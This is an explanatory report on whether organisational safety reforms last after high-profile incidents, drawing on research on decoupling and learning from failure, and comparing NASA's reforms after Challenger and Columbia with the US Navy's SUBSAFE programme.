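# Do Safety Reforms Adopted After High-Profile Incidents Last?

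## What it means for a safety reform to last

A safety reform is a change in rules, bodies, staffing or practice that an organisation adopts, or an outside authority imposes on it, to prevent a repeat of an incident. Such reforms usually follow a public failure, such as a crash, an explosion or a harmful product. The organisation sets up a safety committee, appoints a safety officer, rewrites its procedures and announces the changes. Boeing, Uber, the robotaxi company Cruise and OpenAI have each made reforms of this kind, as NASA and the US Navy did decades earlier. Announcing the changes does not ensure that they survive the next chief executive or the next bad financial year, and checking whether they do is harder than it looks.

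The parts of a safety reform don't all last equally long, which is partly why it is hard to say whether the reform itself has lasted. A company can keep a safety committee for years, with members meeting every quarter to review the incident figures and filing their minutes, while the committee changes no decision. The company could truthfully tell a journalist that the reform is still in place, but an engineer who has watched managers overrule every objection would disagree, and each would be partly right.

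### Five layers of a reform

A hypothetical company runs cable cars up a mountain. A gust throws a cabin against a pylon and injures six passengers. Over the following months, the company adopts a reform with five parts, any one of which can weaken while the other four remain in effect.

| Layer | What the company adopts | How the layer decays on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Written promise | A published rule: the line closes when the wind passes 60 km/h | The company rewrites the rule so that staff need only "take account of" the wind |
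| Body or post | A safety committee, and a safety director who reports to the chief executive | The director resigns, and the operations manager covers the post |
| Staff and money | Six inspectors and a yearly budget for new cable grips | Four years later two inspectors remain, and the company buys grips every other year |
| Power to stop work | The inspector on duty can close the line without asking anyone | The inspector now has to phone the operations manager first |
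| Daily practice | The line closes on windy days | Staff read the wind gauge at the sheltered valley station, not the one at the summit |

A reform persists if it keeps its powers, its resources and its effect on decisions. It decays when it loses any of these, even if no one formally abolishes it. The cable-car reform can decay while the rule is still on the website and the committee still meets. Most of a reform also sometimes survives after its formal structure is gone. If the company dissolved the committee, its mechanics might go on closing the line in high wind because any competent mechanic there would now do so.

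Outsiders can observe some of the five layers more easily than others. Anyone can read the rule, and an annual report will often list the committee's members. Headcounts and budgets sometimes become public. The power to stop work and the daily practice are visible mainly to employees and inspectors, and to investigators after the next accident. Public evidence therefore tends to make a reform look more intact than it is, because the most visible layers are also the easiest to maintain.

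American aviation law makes much the same distinctions. It requires airlines and many aircraft manufacturers to run a safety management system (SMS), a process for finding hazards, judging risks, checking that controls work and reporting problems. eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, the online text of the federal rule, defines an SMS as "the formal, top-down, organization-wide approach to managing safety risk". The company must have a written safety policy signed by an "accountable executive", who controls the operation's money and staff. It must also name the levels of management that may accept a risk, audit its own operations and give employees a confidential way to report hazards without reprisal. These requirements match the five layers only loosely, because authority to accept a risk differs from an inspector's power to refuse one, and the rule requires a clear statement about the necessary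 resources but sets no amount of money.

### Decoupling and reputational repair

Scholars of organisations use the term "decoupling" when a formal structure exists but daily work goes on as if it did not, as when a committee meets and changes nothing. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of research on decoupling, describes this as a gap between policy and practice, and argues that a gap between means and ends has become more common and does more damage. The cable-car company would have a means–ends gap if its inspectors faithfully checked the grips every morning but the real danger lay in the pylons. According to the review, organisations with this second gap become more complex internally, divert resources from their core goals and remain in perpetual reform. A long run of new safety bodies is therefore weak evidence that any of them works. In this report, "decoupling"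 without qualification means the gap between policy and practice.

Decoupling can happen without cynicism. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidance from a European association of safety and reliability specialists, describes how safety procedures become ritual, with people coming to feel that safety is assured when everyone has ticked the right boxes and eventually being unable to explain why a given step is there.

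Reputational repair mainly restores outsiders' confidence rather than changing how an organisation makes risky decisions. ESReDA uses "safety theatre" to describe the ceremonies that follow an accident and show that something is being done. Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, notes that organisations sometimes make changes merely to give an impression of learning. He also describes a less calculated version, in which an organisation under media scrutiny focuses so much on limiting damage to its reputation that it has no attention left to absorb the lesson.

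The definition is based on effect because outsiders can seldom establish motive, and because sincere executives can still create ineffective committees. A single announcement may also both calm customers and change how the work gets done, and distinguishing these effects requires separate tests.

### Dating the start and the end

Measuring how long a reform lasted requires a start date, which differs between layers. Under the American SMS rule, a manufacturer that already held the relevant certificates on 28 May 2024 had to file an implementation plan by 28 November 2024, and has until 28 May 2027 to put the system into operation. Counting from the obligation instead of from the working system can add three years to the reform's apparent life. It is therefore sensible to date each layer separately. This also distinguishes promises that decayed in daily practice from those that never reached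 it. Broekema points out that organisations can lose a lesson from a crisis while the crisis is still going on, before anyone has built the lesson into the work.

The end of a reform is harder to date than its start. Some reforms stop on a known day, as when a company disbands the inspection team. Others fade gradually, and the observer has to decide beforehand what will count as the end, such as the first day on which the wind passed the limit and the line kept running. Even then, the observer can usually only narrow the date to a range. If a visiting inspector found the wind rule working in March 2021 and found staff using the valley gauge in September 2023, the practice ended sometime in those thirty months.

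A missing rule is not always a loss. Lessons go out of date, and the company may have replaced its wind rule with a sensor that cuts the motor automatically. An observer has to check what replaced the old rule before counting its absence as decay.

Some reforms are still working when they are studied, so their full lifespan is unknown. A committee that still works three years after its founding has a lifespan of at least three years, but it may last thirty more or lapse next month. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored, and mishandling it distorts any average. Suppose five cable-car companies adopt the wind rule. At three of them it lapses, after one, three and four years. At the other two it still works, two and six years after adoption. Averaging only the reforms that ended gives about 2.7 years. Treating the other two as if they had ended today gives 3.2. Both figures are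 too low because the two surviving reforms will last longer than they have so far.

The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, uses each company for exactly as long as someone observed it. At each time when a reform ends, let n be the number of reforms still working and under observation just before, and d the number that end. The estimated share surviving past time t is the product of the terms (1 − d/n) for every ending up to t:

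S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n)

At year one, one of the five reforms ends, so the estimated share still in place is 4/5. By year three, the count no longer includes the recent adopter, which has only two years of history. One of the remaining three reforms ends, and the share falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or about 53 per cent. At year four, one of the last two ends, which leaves about 27 per cent. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only five companies, and it assumes that the recent adopter will fare much as the older ones did.

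That assumption is harder to maintain when a company is sold or closes. If the company sells its cable cars, the reform may end, or it may continue under a new owner whom nobody is monitoring. It is better to record the sale as a separate kind of ending, because counting it as decay would treat a business decision as a failure of the reform, and ignoring it would hide a possible loss of protection for passengers.

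The number of years a reform has lasted is also an imperfect measure of its durability. Surviving a budget cut and a change of chief executive within eighteen months is stronger evidence that a rule will last than surviving five calm, profitable years, when there was little reason to drop it. A reform's lifespan is therefore most informative when reported with the pressures it faced.

### How reforms decay

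Attention usually fades first. A catastrophe draws the attention of managers, regulators and outsiders and creates strong pressure for change, but ESReDA observes that this attention is often short-lived. Inquiries take time, and Broekema notes that public interest and political agreement may have faded by the time the lessons are ready. An organisation may well be deciding on staff and money for a reform just as interest in it runs out.

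People also leave, taking with them much of what an organisation learned in a crisis, and a good part of that knowledge is hard to write down. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz wrote, "Organizations have no memory. Only people have memory and they move on." ESReDA quotes him but partly disagrees, since equipment, design rules and operating procedures also preserve what was learned. But a procedure can remain in use after people have forgotten why it exists, and a new supervisor who sees only that the line closes on twenty days a year may reasonably wonder whether ten would be enough.

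If the wind rule works, nobody gets hurt, and each year without an injury looks like another reason to relax it, while the lost fares appear in the accounts every month. This kind of complacency comes from believing that past success guarantees future success, and the longer a reform works, the stronger that belief can become.

When budgets tighten, safety reforms tend to erode in small steps. ESReDA describes organisations drifting towards failure under pressure to cut costs and raise output, with each small departure becoming normal before the next one. An inspection team might shrink from six people to five, then four, without any single cut looking like the end of the reform. The guidance suggests checking whether anyone recorded a risk analysis to justify a fall in maintenance spending.

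New leaders reorganise, which breaks up the teams whose members together remember the lessons. People in new posts focus on their new work rather than on old records, and a new board may keep a policy on paper without knowing the reasons for it. A sale can cause a larger loss of knowledge, because the buyer may never receive the design records and so not know why the plant is built or inspected as it is. A closure ends the policy itself, along with the teams and the knowledge behind it.

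Several of these can happen together, and researchers have tried to measure how fast their combined effect works across many firms. Not all of that effect is organisational forgetting, which Broekema defines as unintentional. A chief executive who knows exactly why the inspectors are there, and dismisses half of them to save money, is acting deliberately. Training, drills and good records help against forgetting but do very little to prevent a decision like this. Preventing it depends on whether somebody outside the chief executive's control can object.

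### What holds a reform in place

Law is the most obvious outside support. Under the SMS rule, an airline must maintain its system for as long as it holds its authorisation to operate, whoever runs the company, and must give the regulator data on request to show that the system exists. The duty continues after attention fades, but it still depends on a regulator who asks for the data and can tell a working system from well-kept paperwork.

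Private parties can also insist on a safety measure. The town that leases the mountainside to the cable-car company could write the wind limit into the lease, a tour operator could make it a condition of sending passengers, and an insurer could refuse cover without it. Each has leverage only while it checks compliance and is prepared to stop dealing with the company. Insurers can also discourage reform. ESReDA notes that companies may fear added legal liability if they admit that a design or procedure needs changing, and that some of this pressure can reach them through their insurer.

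Outside inspectors have no stake in local excuses. In the nuclear industry's peer reviews, a team of ten to twenty people from plants in several countries spends two to three weeks at a host plant, and reviewers return 18 to 36 months later. The return visit helps show whether changes have lasted, because it comes after the initial enthusiasm has had time to fade.

Professional pride helps sustain a reform from inside the organisation, because mechanics who think that running the line in a gale is shoddy work will resist it whatever the current policy is. Professional bodies maintain such standards by circulating accounts of other organisations' failures. Broekema similarly describes storytelling as a way to pass on the reasons for a rule after the people who lived through the accident have gone.

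Prosecutors can add the threat of a criminal case. Under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), they suspend a criminal charge for a set term while a company meets conditions. DPAs were first used with individual offenders. *DPA DOA* (2015), a law-journal article, explains that prosecutors filed a charge in court, agreed to suspend it, and dismissed it if the offender completed what was in effect probation. Federal agreements with organisations followed in the early 1990s. GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009), a study by the US Congress's audit office, lists the usual conditions for a company, which may include reforming its compliance programme, paying restitution to victims and cooperating with investigations of individuals.

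Prosecutors may also require the company to hire an independent monitor, at its own expense, to check for a fixed term that it keeps its promised reforms. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) sets out the US Justice Department's current terms. Candidates must certify that they have not worked for the company in the previous two years, and the company must agree not to employ the monitor for at least two years afterwards. The agreement must state how long the monitorship will last and cap the monitor's hourly rates. Prosecutors should not require a monitor where a regulator can provide enough oversight.

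The company knows from the start when all of this pressure will end. At the end of the term, its leaders certify, under penalty of law, that they have put an effective compliance programme in place. If the company has met its conditions, prosecutors drop the charge and any monitor's work ends. Until then, any good conduct takes place under threat of prosecution. GAO proposed judging these agreements by whether the company carries out the terms and whether it repeats the offence during or after the agreement. Only the second measure can still be applied once the terms no longer bind the company.

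## Studies of many firms: how fast safety lessons fade

One company's history can show that a reform faded, but not how common that is or how long it usually takes. To find out, researchers have studied whole industries, following many firms, plants or mines through their failures. Most measured something a reform should change, such as what managers pay attention to, whether staff follow procedures or how often accidents recur. They seldom tracked a particular committee or rule.

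### Attention after a serious drug error

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that firms alternate between focusing on safety and focusing on other goals. In their theory, a serious error leads a firm to focus more on safety and less on efficiency and innovation. Over time, the focus on safety fades, the other goals regain priority, and another error becomes more likely. They developed the theory from NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents, then tested it on all the pharmaceutical firms that introduced drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1997 and 2004.

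Of the 146 firms in the sample, 48 had a serious error, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. A serious error could be a withdrawal for safety reasons, an FDA refusal to approve a drug, or a new boxed warning on a label. The researchers measured focus on safety by drug testing and articles on new clinical trials, and focus on innovation by patent applications. After an error, testing and articles increased and patent applications fell significantly, but the caution later faded. Neither the paper's abstract nor the university's account gives the size of these changes or how many years they lasted, so these sources are better evidence that caution fades than of how fast it fades.

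Some of the pattern could also arise without any learning or forgetting. If the FDA refuses a firm's drug, the firm may have to run more trials to win approval, and its trial count will drop again once those trials end.

Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, a more recent paper, turned the theory into a simulation. In their model an error raises the firm's attention to safety, and between errors that attention shrinks in proportion to its current level:

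A(t) = A₀e^(−t/T)

Here A₀ is the attention just after the error and T sets the speed of the decline. About 37 per cent of the attention remains after a time T, and about 14 per cent after 2T. Liu and Triantis used no new data, so they assumed T rather than measuring it. In their model, firms that put more emphasis on safety had fewer errors and so learned less from failure.

### Compliance between inspections

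*Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) used several years of FDA inspections to study how well drug plants around the world kept to their routines for maintaining product quality. Adherence tended to decay over time. This tendency was widespread, though plants differed considerably in how far they slipped. An FDA inspection halted the decay. Anand attributed the decay to people who "inevitably get complacent about following steps" (University of Illinois News Bureau, *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*).

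Mergers appeared to cause decay, while acquisitions appeared to halt it. Anand attributed the decay after mergers to struggles over who was in charge and to staff worrying about their jobs. In most of the acquisitions in the data, a larger and healthier company bought a weaker one, and Anand suggested that the buyer brought better quality controls. A sale can therefore strengthen safety routines or destroy knowledge, depending on the buyer.

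The researchers could say less about why some plants avoided the decline. In the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014), Richard Manning of the consultancy Bates White noted that firms with several manufacturing sites lost less quality than firms with one. He added that the study could not establish how to avoid lapses or compare plants beyond the United States and Europe. The trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing reports that, according to the researchers, the plants with the best records had senior managers who enforced the routines under cost and delivery pressure and ran their own internal checks.

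The FDA sees a plant's condition only when it inspects the plant, and the inspection itself changes that condition. The researchers therefore had to infer the decay by comparing the results of inspections that followed shorter and longer gaps. *Erratum*, in which Anand, Gray and Siemsen later corrected the sign of one estimate, shows that they entered the length of the gap as a logarithm, so an increase from one year to two counts as much as an increase from two years to four. They therefore assumed that most of the decay comes early. The FDA also decides which plants to inspect and when, so plants with long gaps may differ from the others in ways that have nothing to do with time.

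Random assignment avoids that last problem. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose some of the workplaces it inspected. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery to estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent.

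The analysis the team had specified in advance gave a weaker result. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a funder's summary of the trial, covers 13,251 hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces selected for inspection had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries than the comparison workplaces over the inspection year and the following three years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 times in 100, which is slightly too often to meet the usual standard for statistical significance. OSHA also inspected 24 per cent of the comparison workplaces within three years, which probably made the measured effect smaller. The trial makes it more plausible that inspections do some lasting good, but an average over four or five years can't show whether the benefit was fading during that time.

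### Accidents after a failure

Studies that count failures directly are more hopeful, at least for rockets. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organisations that launch satellites and spacecraft learned more from failures than from successes and retained the lessons longer. The data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. After a year, organisations retained 89 per cent of what they had learned from failure but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from success.

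These percentages come from a depreciation parameter, which gives older experience less weight when the model predicts the next launch. If the same rate applied every year, 56 per cent of the knowledge from a failure would remain after five years, and half would remain after about six. Knowledge from a success would fall to half in less than eight months.

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, give a serious reason to doubt studies of this type. They simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure, so that the data contained no learning. When they applied the standard method, which predicts the next result from the running totals of past successes and failures, it still produced statistically significant evidence of learning from failure.

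The problem comes from how the two totals grow. If we group the attempts by how many failures came before them, each group except the last is a run of successes that ends in one failure, so the failure always comes when the total of successes is at its highest for that group. The calculation therefore links more past successes to a higher risk of failure, and it compensates by linking more past failures to a lower risk. Every past result also stays in the totals permanently, which makes the usual significance tests detect effects too often.

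Bennett and Snyder then studied American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. The standard method showed transplant centres apparently learning from patients' deaths, but it also produced an apparent effect about twice as large in random data. When they instead compared patients by whether the previous patient had died within a day, they found no sign of learning. If anything, the next patient's risk was higher after such a death.

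They list the launch study among those with a similar design, but they did not reanalyse its data. Madsen and Desai also gave older failures less weight, which may reduce the problem with the significance tests. The 89 per cent figure may be about right, but the evidence for it is weaker than its precision suggests.

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, studied fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. The sample included 20,864 mines and 938 fatal incidents, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*. For two years after a death, a mine was about 85 per cent less likely to have another fatal accident. The effect then began to fade, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident reduced the likelihood of a fatal one by 7 per cent, and only for a year.

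A fatal accident anywhere in the country also reduced the likelihood of one at any other mine by 2.5 to 3 per cent. This effect grew stronger after three or four years, then tapered off. Tighter regulation may explain the delay, according to BYU News.

The 85 per cent figure probably depends on a few accidents. An average mine has a fatal accident once every 250 years, so at that rate the mines in the study would have had only seven or eight further fatal accidents within two years of the 938 incidents. The expected number is higher because large mines have more accidents than the average mine, but it is probably still too low for a precise estimate of the effect's size or timing. Madsen's data also could not show how the mines had become safer.

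### Why some lessons outlast others

On these figures, a launch organisation would still have more than half of what it learned from a failure by the time a mine's risk had returned to normal. This may be partly because the two industries retain lessons in different ways. After a launch failure, investigators document the cause and engineers try to remove it. Madsen thought that a death in a mine reminds people to take more care with procedures they already have.

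Extra care of that kind depends on people who remember the accident. Annual staff turnover in mining was 37 per cent. At that rate, if everyone were equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of the workers employed at the time of an accident would still be there five years later. Those who stay can also forget. *How to Communicate Accidents*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes how the researcher Barry Throness interviewed employees at his own company about major incidents in its records. After three years, hardly anyone remembered an incident except a few people directly connected to it.

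The studies also measure different things, which can change independently. If the cable-car company replaced its wind rule with an automatic sensor, a researcher who counted safety meetings might record a decline, while one who counted injuries would find no increase. Because accidents are rare, staff may also ignore a procedure for years before anyone is hurt, and the accident figures will look excellent until then. Falling attention is therefore a reason to look more closely at a reform, but neither it nor a clean accident record proves whether the protection is still there.

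### Voluntary and forced recalls

Many reforms begin with an order from a regulator or a court. *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) compared carmakers' voluntary recalls with those forced on them, and found that the companies learned only from the voluntary ones. An order can make a company examine a problem it would not have examined on its own, but the company may also do only what the order requires.

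The comparison is imperfect because companies choose when to volunteer, and a carmaker that recalls cars without waiting for an order may already be better at finding faults. Companies can also face outside pressure to recall voluntarily. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, found that news coverage influenced companies' voluntary recalls for severe faults but found no such effect on forced recalls.

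The recall result can be reconciled with the evidence that government inspections restore good practice, because an inspector returns to check routines that the plant is supposed to follow every day, whereas a recall order deals with one fault and then ends. Together, the studies suggest that an imposed reform can last as long as somebody keeps checking it, but that the order alone may not lead a company to search for the next hazard.

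### How ordinary workload wears a reform down

None of these studies shows step by step how a safety practice erodes inside a firm. Lyneis and Madnick (2009), in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, simulated one way this could happen. Their model follows a generic organisation over 36 months, with a backlog of tasks, a staff and a set of safety rules that take time to follow.

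When the backlog grows, people under more pressure skip some safety steps, so each task takes less time. Managers then plan staffing around these shorter times, and staff numbers adjust to match over about six months. The next time work increases, there are too few people to do it safely, so they skip more steps. In the cable-car company, mechanics might cut a ten-minute check of each cabin to eight minutes during a busy month. If the next budget allows eight minutes per cabin, the shorter check becomes standard even though nobody decided to weaken it.

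Two responses counteract a rise in incidents. Workers take more care when incidents become frequent enough to frighten them, but this effect is weak. Managers also enforce the rules when incidents exceed the level they consider acceptable. Lyneis and Madnick tested the managers' response by raising incoming work by 5 per cent from month five onward. Enforcement brought the incident rate back close to its starting point, because the increase was obvious enough for the organisation to add staff.

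They then let the workload vary randomly from month to month around a constant average. From about month 20, safety began to deteriorate slowly, and enforcement could only partly reverse the decline. Each busy spell was too small to justify hiring but lowered the standard a little. The organisation did worse than it had under a permanent increase in work.

When the researchers let the organisation learn from its incidents, its procedures improved, but people followed them less, and by month 36 many of the gains had disappeared. Safety held up when managers set staffing levels on the assumption that everyone would follow every rule, regardless of what people actually did. With staffing set this way, learning from incidents improved safety much further.

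Lyneis and Madnick did not fit the model to any company's records, so its timings can't be used as predictions. The model is useful in practice because it suggests that decay could begin with staffing assumptions, long before an accident. Staffing for full compliance also meant that each employee completed fewer tasks a month, and managers would notice that drop long before they could count the accidents the staffing prevented.

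## NASA and the US Navy: two responses to fatal accidents

Lyneis and Madnick's simulated organisation began to slip after less than two years. NASA and the US Navy each reformed after a fatal accident, and both have records that run for decades. Investigators later compared the two.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned past a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Engineers at the booster's manufacturer had recommended a delay the night before because they feared that cold weather would affect the seals. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, to investigate. In a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", the commission noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference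 about the cold.

### What NASA built after Challenger

The Rogers Commission asked for a headquarters safety office whose chief would report directly to the head of NASA. The office was to have "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it checked. The Commission also wanted NASA to set a flight rate that its resources could support.

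NASA created the safety office in July 1986, a month after the Commission reported. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the next shuttle accident, the office was responsible for safety policy but had no direct authority. The space flight centres in Texas, Alabama and Florida kept their own safety staffs, who answered to the centre directors and relied on the centres and their programmes for funding.

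Some of NASA's departures from the Commission's wording may have been improvements. GAO found that a new safety advisory panel reported to the head of NASA's safety office, although the Commission had suggested that it report to the Shuttle programme manager. NASA officials said this made the panel more independent, which seems reasonable.

NASA also moved control of the Shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center in Texas to headquarters in Washington, to prevent a repeat of the communication failures that had preceded the accident. The Shuttle returned to flight in September 1988. Two years later, congressional auditors concluded that NASA still lacked an "independent and effective safety organization", because the centres' safety offices got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. Most NASA safety managers thought central funding would solve this. The Board found that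 NASA had still not introduced it by 2003.

### The cuts of the 1990s

In early 1991, less than three years after the return to flight, NASA set out to save 3 to 5 per cent of the Shuttle budget each year for five years. The Board traced this goal to a perception that the agency had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and added too many layers of inspection.

Outside pressure soon increased the savings. The Cold War had ended, and NASA's budget stayed roughly flat while the agency tried to build a space station. From 1994, the White House budget office required NASA to cover any overspending on the station from its human spaceflight budget, in which the Shuttle was the only other large programme. The White House's budget request for the Shuttle fell from $4.128 billion for 1993 to $3.208 billion for 2003. The programme lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power over the decade, compared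 with 13 per cent for NASA as a whole. The Board's figures show a similar decline in staffing.

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor staff | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| NASA staff | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| NASA staff at headquarters (included above) | 120 | 12 | −90% |
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |

NASA's leaders had expert support for these cuts. A 1994 outside review found that the first reductions came mainly from efficiencies. In 1995 an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended considerably less NASA oversight. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, replied that calling the Shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at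 the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton objecting that NASA was abandoning its practice of having government and contractor teams check each other's work.

In February 1996 NASA moved control of the Shuttle programme from headquarters back to Johnson Space Center. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, argued that this restored the flawed structure from before the Challenger accident, and he resigned when he failed to stop the move. Headquarters control, introduced as part of the post-Challenger reforms, had lasted about ten years. A new administrator restored it in 2002.

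In October 1996 NASA signed a contract that gave much of the Shuttle's operation to United Space Alliance, a company owned by two of its main contractors. NASA's staff shifted from inspecting the work directly to reviewing the contractor's processes and performance figures. NASA also cut the number of mandatory inspections by more than half.

These changes did no obvious harm at first. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the contract in November 1996 and found no unacceptable risk. After several close calls, however, a team NASA appointed in 1999 warned that the desire to cut costs was weakening risk management, and urged the agency to make its safety organisation an independent overseer again. NASA stopped the downsizing in 2000 and began hiring. It also planned to spend $1.836 billion over five years on Shuttle upgrades, but cut the plan by a third a year later when operating costs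 rose.

### Columbia and the return of old causes

Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers spent much of the flight trying to get images of the damage, but managers turned them down.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA still had no independent safety oversight. The Shuttle programme bought safety services from the centres, so it paid the experts who were supposed to check it. One division chief at Johnson represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at once, and had to give an independent assessment of his own work. The head of safety at headquarters signed the certificate of readiness before each flight. But the safety staff could not do their own detailed analysis, so they could either approve the programme's conclusions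 or argue in a meeting against people who knew more.

The Board also argued that the causes of the first accident had returned. It based this largely on how NASA handled two known faults, the eroding seals and the falling foam, which both violated the Shuttle's design requirements. When each fault first appeared, the Shuttle came home safely, and engineers concluded that the design could tolerate the damage. NASA then treated each later flight that survived the fault as evidence that the fault was acceptable, even when the damage got worse.

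In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off the fuel tank and hit one of the boosters. Managers classified the problem as less serious than earlier cases. They set a deadline for a fix after the next flight, then postponed it until after the Columbia mission that followed. The budget was tight, and managers were trying to meet a February 2004 date for a space station launch. Once engineers became worried, managers asked them to prove that the Shuttle was in danger, just as managers had done the night before the Challenger launch. The Board concluded from these parallels and the history of cuts that management decisions had gradually undone many of the changes made after 1986.

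NASA undid only some of the reforms proposed after Challenger. It never gave the safety office direct authority. Headquarters control ended on a known date, while the staff and inspections shrank over several years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said it would be inaccurate to claim that NASA ran the Shuttle in 2003 as it had before Challenger.

Investigators who know that a shuttle has crashed may also find similarities that seemed unimportant at the time. The warnings of 1990, 1995 and 1999 are harder to dismiss as hindsight because they predate the Columbia accident.

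The accident record alone is weak evidence of whether the reforms lasted. Challenger was the 25th flight and Columbia the 113th, so the Shuttle had one fatal accident in its first 25 flights and one in the next 88. If the two accidents had been distributed at random among the 113 flights, the chance of at least one in the first 25 would have been about 40 per cent. The apparent improvement could easily be luck, and so could the timing of the second accident. Records of who had authority, staff and money are much better evidence of decay here than the number of accidents.

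### How the Navy certifies a submarine

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), given to Congress after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, describes what the Navy thinks happened. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found 14 per cent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints could have been substandard. The Navy believes that at least one failed and flooded the engine room. Spray then shorted out electrical equipment and the reactor shut down, while ice blocked the pipes carrying the air needed to empty the ballast tanks and bring the boat up.

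The Navy restricted how deep its submarines could dive and, in June 1963, created SUBSAFE, a programme to keep water out of submarines and help them surface if it gets in. The first step is to define a boundary around every structure, system and component that matters for those two purposes. Anyone who works on parts inside the boundary must produce signed records of the materials, welding and tests. If the records are missing, the Navy does not certify the submarine, even if the work was good.

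Before sea trials, the manager responsible for the submarine presents these records to a certifying official. Representatives of two other offices attend, and any participant can stop the process until someone resolves a problem. A second review follows the trials. Certification must continue for the life of the submarine. If a mechanic opens a certified system ten years later, the people who authorise, perform and test the repair must all sign for it.

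SUBSAFE divides authority among three offices. The technical authority sets the standards and approves any exceptions. The safety and quality assurance office audits the organisations that do the work. The programme manager handles cost and schedule, and cannot relax a safety requirement alone. The Board found that NASA's Shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the costs, the technical requirements and the waivers to those requirements. By 2003 NASA had issued 3,233 waivers for components whose failure could destroy a shuttle and its crew, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

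SUBSAFE audits come in two types. One examines a single submarine's records and a sample of its installed equipment. The other examines whether an organisation's procedures can produce safe work, and the Navy applies it to contractors, shipyards and its own headquarters.

The Navy also tries to keep the reason for these rules from being forgotten as people leave. In mandatory annual training, staff watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. By 2003 the Navy's separate nuclear propulsion programme had also taught more than 5,000 people about NASA's Challenger accident. The Board found that NASA itself had not focused on any of its own accidents in training new engineers.

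### SUBSAFE's record, and USS Scorpion

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 13 in the 40 years after SUBSAFE began. It lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee from 2010 to 2012, wrote that the Navy lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine in the programme's first 50 years.

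Chance can't plausibly explain the fall in losses from 13 to one, but SUBSAFE may not explain all of it. The earlier period covers several generations of submarines, including some built before the First World War ended, and better design and training would probably have reduced losses even without SUBSAFE.

The loss of Scorpion is not evidence against certification, because the Navy had not certified the submarine. Sullivan added that the evidence points to a cause SUBSAFE would not have prevented. If he is right, the loss doesn't show how well the programme prevents flooding. But that judgement comes from the Navy, which has an interest in the programme's reputation.

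The loss of Scorpion counts against any claim that the Navy had made its whole fleet safe by 1968. Nearly five years after SUBSAFE began, the Navy was still sending an uncertified submarine to sea. No certified submarine has been lost, but that record leaves out the boats the reform had not yet reached.

### NASA's second round of reform

NASA had started to learn from the Navy before it lost Columbia. The two began comparing safety practices in August 2002, and NASA published what it had learned so far in the *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), six weeks before the accident.

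The Board then recommended an arrangement close to the Navy's, with an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, that would be responsible for the Shuttle's technical standards and have sole power to waive them. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct control of the programme's safety staff, much as the Rogers Commission had asked 17 years earlier. Warwick reported that the Board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before the next flight. The rest were for the longer term, because the Board had no confidence that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone would keep the Shuttle safe for more than a few years.

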